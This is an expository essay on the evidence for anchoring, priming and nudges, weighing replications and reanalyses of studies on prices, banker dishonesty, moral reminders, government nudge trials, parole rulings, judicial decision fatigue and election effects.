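Psychologists agree much more about whether standard anchoring occurs than about how it works. The oldest explanation, which Tversky and Kahneman gave in 1974, is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and moves away from it in steps, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Somebody who thinks the Mississippi could be anywhere from 300 to 1,500 miles long would stop at 300 if the anchor were 70 and at 1,500 if it were 2,000. Some theorists regard stopping early as an efficient use of limited computing capacity.

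If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time. The first study was a poor test. Participants estimated the lengths of 30 rivers, and some had a limit of two minutes for the whole list. Most of them got through only 12 to 17 rivers, while those without a limit took a median of about four and a half minutes to do all 30. Both groups therefore spent around nine seconds on each river.

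The fourth study limited the time for each question and used classic items like the Mississippi one. Anchoring appeared as usual, and the time limit made no difference. Two other studies also limited the time per question, but their unusual response formats weakened or removed anchoring, so they are weaker evidence about its cause.

Effort may affect anchoring more than time does. In a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports stronger anchoring among people under extra mental burden, as expected if adjusting away from an anchor takes effort. People who wrote down each step they took in a price negotiation also moved in one direction from the anchor, with each step smaller than the last.

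Selective accessibility, the main rival, is itself a priming theory. On this account, a person who compares the answer with an anchor briefly considers whether the anchor could be right, and so thinks of facts that fit it. Those facts then come to mind more easily when the person makes an estimate. In an experiment by Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2000), people considered whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. They then recognised names such as "Mercedes" faster than names such as "Golf" after the high anchor, and the reverse after the low one.

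This theory needs only semantic priming, which is well established, so the failure of behavioural priming does not refute it. But it has other problems. In 2019, a team led by Adam Harris failed to replicate one of its key results. The theory is also so loose that some researchers used it to predict that mental exhaustion would strengthen anchoring, while others used it to predict the opposite. A later preregistered experiment found no effect of exhaustion. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues call the theory falsified. That is a little strong, because a failed replication removes support for a mechanism but does not show that it never operates.

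Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor distorts how people use the response scale without changing what they believe about the thing they are judging. After thinking about 70 miles, a person may feel that 300 is a large number of miles, and so give that figure for a river they still picture as very long. This would explain why anchors in a different unit have less effect.

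Scale distortion explains anchoring on prices less well. If it were the main cause, the size of the effect should depend on the range of the anchors, whether or not they are plausible prices for the product. Yoon and colleagues used anchors from $0 to $99 for several products and found stronger anchoring when more people's valuations fell in the middle of that range. In one of their experiments, only about 8 per cent of valuations of a box of chocolates lay between $25 and $75, compared with 67 per cent for a keyboard. The correlation between anchor and valuation was 0.12 for the chocolates and 0.26 for the keyboard. Insufficient adjustment predicts this pattern, because someone who would pay at most $15 for chocolates should adjust down to about $15 from any higher anchor.

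Another proposal is closer to behavioural priming. *Anchors aweigh* (Oppenheimer, LeBoeuf and Brewer, 2008) reported that people gave higher numerical estimates after drawing long lines than after drawing short ones, and suggested that the lines primed a general sense of largeness. If so, anchoring would not require a number. But Schley and Weingarten found that anchors from other dimensions have little or no effect, which counts against such a general mechanism.

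### Prices from Social Security numbers

Anchoring matters to economics because it seems to affect what people will pay, as well as their factual estimates. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their Social Security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it.

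If the experimenters picked a student's stated maximum to count, they drew a price at random, and the student had to buy the product at that price if it was below the maximum. Students therefore did best by stating the most they were really willing to pay. A student who thinks a book is worth $20 but states $10 could miss the chance to buy it for $15, and one who states $30 might have to pay $25.

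Students with higher digits offered more for every product. The fifth of students with the highest digits typically offered two to three times as much as the fifth with the lowest. Yet students in general valued the products consistently relative to one another, for example offering more for a rare wine than for an average one. Ariely and his colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people know which things they value more, but an accident can set the general level of what they will pay. This seriously challenged economists' usual practice of treating the amount people will pay as evidence of stable preferences.

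Later results conflicted. In 2010, Bergman and colleagues found a significant effect for five of six products among 116 Swedish students. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no significant effect for any of six products among 78 American students, who generated random numbers on a computer. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues varied the source of the number, the way they recruited students and the stated purpose of the exercise. None of these made a significant difference. In their first experiment, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average offer by 19 cents, with an interval from 12 to 26 cents.

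Yoon and colleagues pooled 30 results from the five data sets and found a correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the amount people would pay, which corresponds to a d of about 0.56. This is clearly smaller than the 0.825 for anchoring in general, although the comparison is rough because these anchors varied continuously and most other studies compare one high number with one low one. They found no sign that publication bias explained the result.

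*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a larger experiment in Amsterdam. Each of 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce an anchor price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. Students with above-median anchors asked for €6.07 on average, and the rest €5.79. Each extra euro in the anchor raised the asking price by 2 cents, with an interval from −10 to 14 cents, which excludes the 19-cent effect in Yoon and colleagues' first experiment. The bottles cost €6 or €7.50 in the shops, so implausible anchors cannot explain the small effect.

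The table gives the average valuation among people with the highest fifth of anchors, divided by the average among those with the lowest fifth. A ratio of 1 means no anchoring.

| Experiment | People | Source of the number | Ratio for comparable products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, 2003 | 55 | Social Security number | 2.16 to 3.46 |
| Bergman and colleagues, 2010 | 116 | Social security number | 2.11 and 2.68 |
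| Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012 | 78 | Random number from a computer | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment | 116 | Social Security number or shuffled card | 1.26 to 1.81 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | Two rolls of a die | 1.07 |

Anchors have also had modest effects on real payments. *Anchoring in Payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) reports 16 field studies with 21,997 people who could pay whatever they wanted. According to figures Ioannidis and colleagues compiled, people given a high anchor paid about 13 per cent more than those given a low one, an effect size of 0.14. A suggested payment is a reasonable hint about what others pay, so following it need not be a mistake.

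### Is attention enough?

Attention to the number may explain why some anchors work and others do not. Wilson, Houston and colleagues argued in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996) that an uninformative number can act as an anchor even when people are not asked to compare it with the quantity they are estimating, provided they pay enough attention to it. In one of their experiments, people who copied out numbers five times showed more anchoring than people who copied them once, and copying once had no effect. This could explain why the number in a restaurant's name does not affect people's estimates. But Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman reported in 2002 that anchoring without a comparison was fragile.

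Attention cannot be the whole explanation. The Amsterdam students rolled the dice themselves, entered the result and decided whether to sell at that price, yet the number had no detectable effect. Anchoring also does not need repeated attention to one number. Yoon and colleagues suspected that copying the same price six times had influenced their students, so they ran another experiment in which each product had its own price, and the effect was at least as large.

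In the successful experiments, people considered the number as a possible answer, asking themselves whether the river could be 2,000 miles long or whether the keyboard was worth $60. People never consider a shirt number or the name of a phone as a possible answer in this way. Standard anchoring therefore gives little support to the claim that incidental cues influence judgement, because the experimenter's question makes the number part of the task.

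The Amsterdam result shows that considering the number is not always enough either. Ioannidis and colleagues think people also have to believe the number is informative. They compared valuation experiments with real stakes and found sizeable effects where people could have taken the anchor as a hint, but none where it was plainly random. In one earlier experiment, about a third of participants had said they considered their Social Security number informative about the value of what they were judging. If this explanation is right, people are too ready to treat a number as a hint, although using a hint is sensible in itself.

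The evidence for this explanation is still thin, since the plainly random group contains only five results from two research teams. Other results fit it badly. In Yoon and colleagues' first experiment, prices drawn from a deck of 100 numbered cards moved offers by 21 cents per dollar, and Social Security numbers moved them by 18 cents. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that the instructions did not rule out a link between the cards and the products. But the students drew their number before they saw any products and then used it for all six, so it is hard to see what they could have thought it revealed about each product.

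Tversky and Kahneman's most famous anchor also appeared to be random. Participants watched a wheel of fortune, which the experimenters had secretly fixed to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their median estimates were 25 per cent after seeing 10 and 45 per cent after seeing 65. Most people know much less about United Nations membership than about the price of wine, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports weaker anchoring among people who felt they knew more. A plainly random number may therefore still influence people's estimates when they know little about the subject.

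## What became of priming in economics and public policy?

Economists usually assume that people's preferences are stable, so they were troubled by findings that the prices people would pay shifted with their Social Security numbers. But economists also used priming to study questions that ordinary data cannot settle, such as whether belonging to a religion or a profession changes how people behave. *Priming in Economics* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2016) reviews this work.

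If religious people give more to charity than others, their religion may have made them generous, or generous people may be more likely to become religious. Experimenters can't randomly assign people to a religion, but they can remind a randomly chosen half of a congregation of their faith and see whether that half gives more than the other.

### Making an identity count for more

The theory behind these experiments comes from George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argued in 2000 that each person has several identities, such as woman, Catholic and accountant. Each identity has norms, and people find it uncomfortable to break them. A simple way to write the idea is

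behaviour = (1 − w) × own inclination + w × norm

where w is the weight the identity has at that moment. A prime is supposed to increase w, so

change in behaviour = increase in w × (norm − own inclination)

Suppose a banker would normally never lie about losing a coin toss, but the norm at his bank is to lie about half of the losses. If questions about his job raise w, the weight he gives the bank's norm, from 0 to 0.3, he will lie about 15 per cent of his losses. Someone who sees only the change can infer that the bank's norm is less honest than the banker.

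Economists used priming widely, nearly always with real money at stake. In the studies that Cohn and Maréchal review, Asian-Americans became more patient when reminded of their ethnicity, but reminders of race had no significant effect on African-Americans. Protestants reminded of their religion contributed more to a common fund, while Catholics contributed less. Prisoners reminded of their crimes cheated more.

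The second equation also shows a weakness of the method. If a prime has no effect, either it failed to increase w or the norm is the same as people's own inclination. Few of these studies measured the norm separately, so a researcher who assumes that priming works can interpret almost any result, including no effect, as a discovery about the group. Cohn and Maréchal acknowledge that it is often hard to tell which idea a prime has activated. They recommend control groups and direct checks on what came to participants' minds.

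The economists' claim is weaker than Bargh's in that it does not require people to be unaware of anything. But the primes are still incidental cues, since being asked about their employer gives people no reason to lie about a coin toss.

### Bankers and coin tosses

The best-known of these experiments is Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. It involved 128 employees of a large international bank. About half answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, and the rest answered questions unrelated to work, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but people were paid only if their reported winnings were at least as high as those of a randomly chosen participant in an earlier study.

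Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average 50 per cent wins. Bankers who had answered questions about topics such as television reported 51.6 per cent wins, and those who had answered questions about work reported 58.2 per cent. If nobody reported a win as a loss, the second group reported about 16 per cent of their losing tosses as wins.

Cohn and colleagues also checked whether the prime had brought banking to mind. Participants completed word fragments such as "_ _oker", which could become "broker" or "smoker", and those asked about work produced more banking words (36 per cent against 26).

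The difference in reported wins was only just significant (p = 0.033). Based on the published intervals, the effect size was about d = 0.4. A study of this size would detect a true effect that large only slightly more than half the time. In a further sample of 80 employees from other banks, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.069).

To find out whether the effect was specific to bankers, Cohn and colleagues ran the experiment with 133 people from other industries and 222 students, and neither group cheated significantly more when primed. According to figures from the paper's supplement, which Collins (2022) cites in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, employees in other industries reported 59.8 per cent wins without the prime and 55.8 with it. Students, who were primed with questions about banks, reported 57.9 per cent without the prime and 56.4 with it. The bankers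 who were not asked about work were therefore the only honest group, and Collins says one could equally conclude that bankers are unusually honest outside work. He believes neither explanation and thinks the results are noise.

Cohn and colleagues reported no significant difference between unprimed bankers and unprimed students. But if the unprimed bankers' low figure was partly luck, so was the gap between them and the primed bankers.

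Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, proposed that the prime had brought out professional behaviour rather than a dishonest culture. As Collins explains it, bankers are used to weighing risk against reward, and the competitive payment rewarded people who did so. Cohn and colleagues had found that the questions about work did not make people say they cared more about being the best. This is evidence against the idea that the prime increased their desire to compete, but not against the idea that it brought out a habit of playing to win.

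### The attempt to repeat the bankers study

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, gave the same task to 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They found some dishonesty, but no significant increase among bankers who had been asked about their work. If the prime had added 6.6 percentage points, as in the original study, the larger sample would almost certainly have shown it.

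The team approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 2019). Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct had probably refused, and that a commercial bank may have a different culture from one that trades and manages investments (Ritter, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, 2019). About a third of the new participants had heard of the original study.

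These are reasonable objections, and Rahwan and colleagues accept the first. The original study used employees of a bank involved in several legal disputes over its conduct, so the bank's norms may have been worse. A 2014 summary from the University of Zurich also said the results could not show that banking in general has a dishonest culture. The original paper's abstract was less cautious and attributed the problem to "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry".

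But if the prime reveals a bank's culture only where that culture is bad, and such banks will not take part, then nobody can check the original result. The evidence that questions about work make bankers dishonest still consists of two small samples from one team. Collins rightly adds that a failed prime does not show that the banks' cultures are honest either, because months of working among dishonest colleagues could change people in ways that seven questions cannot.

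Economists have continued to use priming. In one experiment, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal found that bankers took less financial risk when reminded of their profession, and concluded that professional norms do not generally encourage risk-taking. Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss (2024) tested truth-telling among scientists and found that priming identity had the opposite effect in North America to the one it had in Southern Europe and East Asia. Norms may differ between regions, and over-reporting did correlate with other measures of dishonesty in each country. But when a prime does nothing, chance can also produce effects that change sign from group to group.

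Snir, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Large Effects of Small Cues*, report that students were more likely to maximise profits when cues presented a decision as economic, and less likely when cues emphasised social norms. The effect was at least as large as the usual difference between economics students and others. However, people may infer from such cues what kind of decision they are making, which gives them a reason to choose differently that they would not get from a list of unrelated words.

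### Reminders to be honest

Moral reminders seemed to be an obvious way to reduce cheating. Mazar, Amir and Ariely argued in 2008 that people cheat enough to profit but not so much that they have to stop thinking of themselves as honest. If cheating this way is easier when people aren't thinking about their own standards, then reminding them should make them cheat less.

In their first experiment, participants recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then solved number puzzles. Some could exaggerate their scores for money. Among these participants, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average than those who had recalled books (d = 0.48).

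Twenty-five laboratories repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, published in 2018. In the main analysis, with 4,674 people from 19 laboratories, those who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.31, so the prime could have reduced claims by at most about a tenth of a puzzle. This failure is more striking than the one with old-age words because a commandment against lying is at least relevant to whether one should lie.

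Moving the signature to the top of a form seemed a cheap way to put the same idea into practice. People usually sign at the bottom, after they have decided what to report. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that signing first made people more honest. In their field experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top declared about 10 per cent more miles driven than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

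In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported several failed attempts to reproduce the effect. One was a preregistered replication of an original laboratory experiment, and it had more than 1,200 participants. The researchers had also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different odometer readings before anyone signed, which random assignment should have prevented.

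In August 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Most real drivers cover a moderate distance in a year, and a few drive very far. In this file, distances up to 50,000 miles were all about equally common, and no distance was higher. The journal retracted the paper the next month. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. Because of the fabrication, the field experiment can no longer be used as evidence. The evidence that signing first has no effect comes from the failed replications of 2020, not from the fabrication.

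### Priming in government

The British government took up priming in 2010, when the idea's reputation was at its height. That year the Cabinet Office and the Institute for Government, a think tank, published *MINDSPACE*, a guide to help officials change people's behaviour without new laws. The title is an acronym for nine influences on behaviour: messenger, incentives, norms, defaults, salience, priming, affect, commitments and ego. Under priming, the guide reported that words about old age make people walk more slowly.

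That year the government also set up the Behavioural Insights Team, often called the Nudge Unit. In 2014 the team published a shorter guide, *EAST*, which advised officials to make the desired behaviour easy, attractive, social and timely. Priming no longer had its own heading, but the change was mainly meant to give officials something simpler.

Pictures of watching eyes were among the most promising primes for policy, because posters are easy to put up. In 2017 Stephanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses of experiments on generosity, which found no effect on how much people gave or on whether they gave anything. Two years later, Keith Dear and colleagues combined 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour, such as littering, and found that watching eyes reduced it by about a third.

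Images of eyes may deter bad behaviour without encouraging generosity, but the research on deterrence is small and open to the same publication bias as other priming research. In a well-known study of bicycle theft, the posters also warned thieves in writing that they were being watched, which could have deterred them without any priming.

### Do nudges depend on priming?

A nudge changes how options are presented without changing the options or their prices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in a 2008 book, and many readers learned about nudges and priming together. But most nudges do not depend on the mechanism that priming researchers proposed.

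A default is the option people get if they do nothing. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. About 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of employees hired in the year before the change. Staying in required no effort, and some employees may have taken the default as a recommendation. Neither explanation requires an unconscious association between a word and an action, as priming does.

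Reminders work because people forget, and clearer letters work because they inform people. People must notice a reminder or letter for it to work, whereas an old-age prime supposedly works only while its influence goes unnoticed. Defaults also seem to work even when people are told about them. In a 2015 study, George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a default might influence their choices about end-of-life care, and it still did.

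The failed priming experiments are direct evidence only against nudges that use incidental cues, such as pictures of eyes or an office photograph meant to evoke achievement. Research on other nudges could still have the same statistical weaknesses, and researchers have disputed the size of those nudges' effects since 2022.

### One average for many nudges

That year, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data by averaging many models of publication bias, giving most weight to those that fit the data best. The table shows the results, with 95 per cent intervals for the corrected figures. "Structure" includes defaults and changes in effort, and "assistance" includes reminders.

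| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected d, using only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

Many of the intervals stop at exactly zero because the method gives some weight to models that assume no effect. For nudges as a whole, the Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. The most precise results alone favoured an effect by about three to one. The title is therefore easy to misread, because a lack of evidence for an average effect is different from evidence that there is none.

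Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.06 and 0.08. They emphasised the variation in effects more than the averages. Assuming severe publication bias, 95 per cent of the true effects would lie within 1.14 of an average of 0.03, so some nudges would help a great deal and others would do serious harm. They would expect a large and consistent effect from only a few nudges, including defaults.

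Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the largest and smallest effects for food. The largest, with a d of 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta on some days and customers ate more. The smallest, −0.24, came from a menu that put vegetarian dishes in a separate section, which the researchers had expected to *reduce* orders for those dishes. The average of the two, 1.42, would be of no practical use to a restaurant. Barbara Rolls, who worked on the pasta study, said that it had not involved a nudge.

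Simmons and colleagues also thought the corrected figures were implausible because they implied that every financial nudge has an effect of zero. The pension example supports their view. They suspect that researchers rarely test nudges whose effects are already obvious, which would make the published average too low.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and his colleagues said they would now put "No Overall Evidence" in the title. But they defended averages as protection against lucky results. In one study, text messages reminding teenagers to go to bed had no significant effect on the whole sample, but the effect among the 20 white participants was d = 1.18. Maier and his colleagues reduced this estimate to 0.07 using the corrected average for similar nudges. Some reduction is sensible for a subgroup of 20, but 0.07 is right only if bedtime messages are much like the other nudges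 in that average.

They also calculated that only 21.5 per cent of nudges in academic studies have a true effect above 0.3. This estimate assumes that the effects follow a normal curve with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The same curve implies that about 14 per cent of nudges backfire badly, with effects below −0.3.

### The reanalyses of 2026

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* disputes that assumption. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, 91 per cent of the reported effects are positive. A normal curve centred near zero can fit them only if a great many negative results went unpublished. The same pattern could also arise if few nudges backfire, most do little and some work well. The published data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

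Replication Index then analysed only the positive results. It estimated that their average true effect was 0.37 (interval 0.14 to 0.60) and that about 72 per cent of the significant ones would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. This is good evidence that some nudges work. But an average of positive results is bound to be positive. Even if true effects were spread evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, those above zero would average 0.24. An official choosing a nudge does not know beforehand whether its effect will be positive.

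The other reanalysis, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower set of behaviours. It used 144 effects from 91 field studies that tried to make people behave in greener ways without paying them. The average effect was 0.09 before correction and zero after it, with a Bayes factor of 63.5 to 1 in favour of no average effect.

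That verdict depends almost entirely on PET, the straight-line correction for small studies. When Hardaker and colleagues left out PET and the related method PEESE, the average effect was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive. The 11 effects they classed as nudges were larger than most, averaging 0.17 after the full correction, though the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. Information campaigns averaged close to zero with either method.

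### What government trials found

Government trials avoid much of this argument, because the teams that run them keep records of the failures too. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) obtained all the trials run by two large American nudge units and analysed 126 of them, which covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17 per cent. In published academic trials, the average increase was 8.7 points.

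DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The units mostly changed letters, emails and similar messages, and rarely tested defaults, so their average effect is weak evidence of how well automatic enrolment works.

An increase of 1.4 percentage points is much smaller than the effects reported in academic studies, but it is well established and can be worthwhile when a better letter costs almost nothing. Among a million people, 14,000 more would renew a licence or claim a benefit. To detect a change from 17 to 18.4 per cent with 80 per cent power, a trial needs about 12,000 people in each group, which a government can easily reach by letter.

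## Do hunger, weather and sports results sway important decisions?

Researchers have searched records of decisions by officials and voters for unintended influences, such as a judge's lunch or a football result. These studies avoid the usual objections to laboratory experiments because the decisions mattered to the people making them. But nobody assigned these events at random, so something that coincided with them may explain the decisions instead, a problem known as confounding.

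Hunger and heat would work through a person's physical state or mood rather than by bringing a concept to mind, so they are not primes and could affect judges even if behavioural priming does not exist. They belong in the same dispute because, like primes, they are incidental cues that supposedly have large effects.

### Parole before and after a meal

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and took two meal breaks that divided the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65 per cent after a break. All eight judges ruled favourably more often at the start of a session than at the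 end.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, and that a tired judge takes the easier option of refusing. Consistent with this, favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes against 5.2). But the researchers had not measured tiredness, and they acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest. Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, was less cautious, writing in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that fatigue and hunger probably both played a role.

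This interpretation holds only if stronger cases did not tend to come first. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and judges chose when to take a break without knowing which case came next. The seriousness of the crime and the other recorded facts showed no pattern within sessions that could explain the fall.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this later in 2011, after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. In their own data, prisoners without lawyers succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with lawyers.

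This could explain only part of the decline. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, those figures imply a fall from 35 to 15 per cent, not from 65 to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took account of lawyers, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was still as steep.

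### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner was suspicious of the size of the effect. A fall from 65 to 5 per cent is equivalent to a d of 1.96, whereas a replication in 23 laboratories had put the effect of mental depletion at 0.04. He therefore simulated a judge who is never tired or biased, to see whether the same pattern would appear:

1. The judge receives 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 per cent deserve a favourable ruling.
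2. Favourable rulings take 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, as in the Israeli data.
3. Each session lasts up to 60 minutes. If the next case would overrun, the judge leaves it for the start of the next session.

Suppose five minutes remain. Only 12 per cent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. Among the cases that the judge can still hear, the favourable share is

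(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13, or 13 per cent.

The longer cases, which more often succeed, then open the next session and raise its success rate. In the simulation, the rate fell from about 45 per cent to nearly zero.

The simulated judge has to guess how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues say real judges could not do. Glöckner thought that the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might help them estimate it. When the simulated judge could not predict case length at all, the fall shrank to about 15 points. The simulation also cannot easily explain why real judges started the day at 65 per cent, since they would rarely have carried cases over from the day before. Glöckner concluded that planning might account for a fall of 15 to 45 points and that other factors probably contributed.

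Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, accepted that the order of cases was random and tested the depletion explanation instead. If granting parole is more tiring than refusing it, a judge who has already granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next one. In the original data, such a judge was more likely to grant it. The evidence was more mixed when they allowed for differences in how judges tired, but overall they found little support for this version of the depletion theory. They add that a more general kind of fatigue could still explain the decline.

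Two of the original researchers have since returned to the same parole boards. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected new data from 2005 to 2008 and found a decline about half as large, from roughly 60 to 30 per cent across 804 rulings. They confirmed that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline remained both for prisoners with lawyers and for those without. They also tested Glöckner's account, in which judges save long cases for after the break, and found that the first cases in a session were not longer than the last. Leaving out the last cases of each session made little difference to the decline.

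This is the best evidence that a prisoner's place in the queue matters, and it makes Glöckner's explanation less likely. It is not an independent replication, though, and a confidentiality agreement prevents the team from sharing the data.

### Other courts and a medical helpline

Much larger records from the United States show smaller effects. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) studied 96,318 pretrial release hearings before 41 judges. Release rates fell considerably during a shift, but mostly because the cases changed. After they adjusted for charges, criminal records and other differences, the rate fell by about 6 percentage points in the hours before lunch and before dinner, and not at all in the sessions after those meals. It also did not rise when judges returned from eating. This counts strongly against hunger as the cause, because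 if hunger made judges harsher, they should become more lenient after a meal.

*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) reports that in an Arkansas traffic court, the chance of a judge dismissing a charge at a first hearing fell from about 30 per cent at the start of a session to under 18 per cent at the end. Court staff said that the order of cases was random. There was no such decline at trials, and fines did not rise. Hemrajani and Hobert had expected trials to differ, because first hearings take about a minute and matter less.

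The most careful test is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), which studied nurses on a Swedish telephone helpline who rated how urgently callers needed care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the main study, which few others in this field have done. Because calls went more or less at random to the nurses on duty, the researchers could compare nurses near the end of a morning shift with others who had just started an afternoon shift. They also compared calls before and after breaks. They expected tired nurses to give their own most usual rating more often and to rate cases as more urgent. In every main test, the data favoured no difference by more than 22 to 1. The researchers caution that a weaker effect, or one specific to other settings, is still possible.

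These studies make it plausible that some officials become a little less lenient during a session. They give no reason to expect a fall from 65 per cent to zero elsewhere, or to attribute the decline to hunger.

### Football, elections and hot days

Confounding is less of a problem with football, because the result of a match is close to random once we allow for the betting odds. In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that when a college football team won in the ten days before an American election, the party in office gained about 1.6 percentage points of the vote in the team's home county. They suggested that a win puts voters in a good mood and that voters credit the government for it.

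Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes agreed in 2015 that the method was sound, but they thought the result was a false positive. They tested what else should be true if football really affected voters. For example, when one party holds the presidency and the other holds a Senate seat being contested on the same day, a win should help each party in the race for the office it holds. They found no such pattern. The supposed effect was also larger in counties with less interest in college football, and professional football, which is more popular, had no effect.

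Healy and his colleagues replied that critics should consider all the evidence together, including a survey in which surprising basketball results had affected approval of the president. The two sides debated the effect again in 2023, when Malhotra, Mo and two new colleagues published further tests, and still disagreed about whether it was real. Each of Fowler and Montagnes's comparisons is too noisy to be decisive alone, but if the effect were real, more of them should have supported it.

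The dispute over temperature was easier to settle. In 2019 Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported, from 207,000 American immigration cases decided between 2000 and 2004, that a 10°F rise in temperature reduced the share of favourable rulings by about 1.1 percentage points, from an average of about 16 per cent. In a 2022 reanalysis, Holger Spamann found errors in the data and the code. Correcting them reduced the estimate by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the data to cover 1990 to 2019, the estimate changed sign, and the larger sample ruled out an effect of the original size. The original study's large sample made a chance result less likely but could not protect against coding errors. Meier and colleagues still cited the original finding in 2025 as evidence that mood affects judges.

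### Noise without a culprit

Even if these cues have little effect, judges may still be as inconsistent as psychologists have claimed, because a person's judgements can vary a great deal without any one cue being responsible. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this occasion noise, meaning variation in one person's judgements of the same case on different occasions. It does not include lasting differences between people, such as one judge always being harsher than another.

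Imagine a judge who grants parole when her impression of a prisoner is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. One prisoner's case deserves almost exactly 50. On any given day, 400 small things, such as how she slept or which document she read first, each raise or lower her impression by half a point, independently and with equal probability. The standard deviation of their combined effect is

0.5 × √400 = 10 points.

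A judge who would grant a prisoner parole on about half of all days would reach opposite decisions about half the time if she heard the case afresh on two different days.

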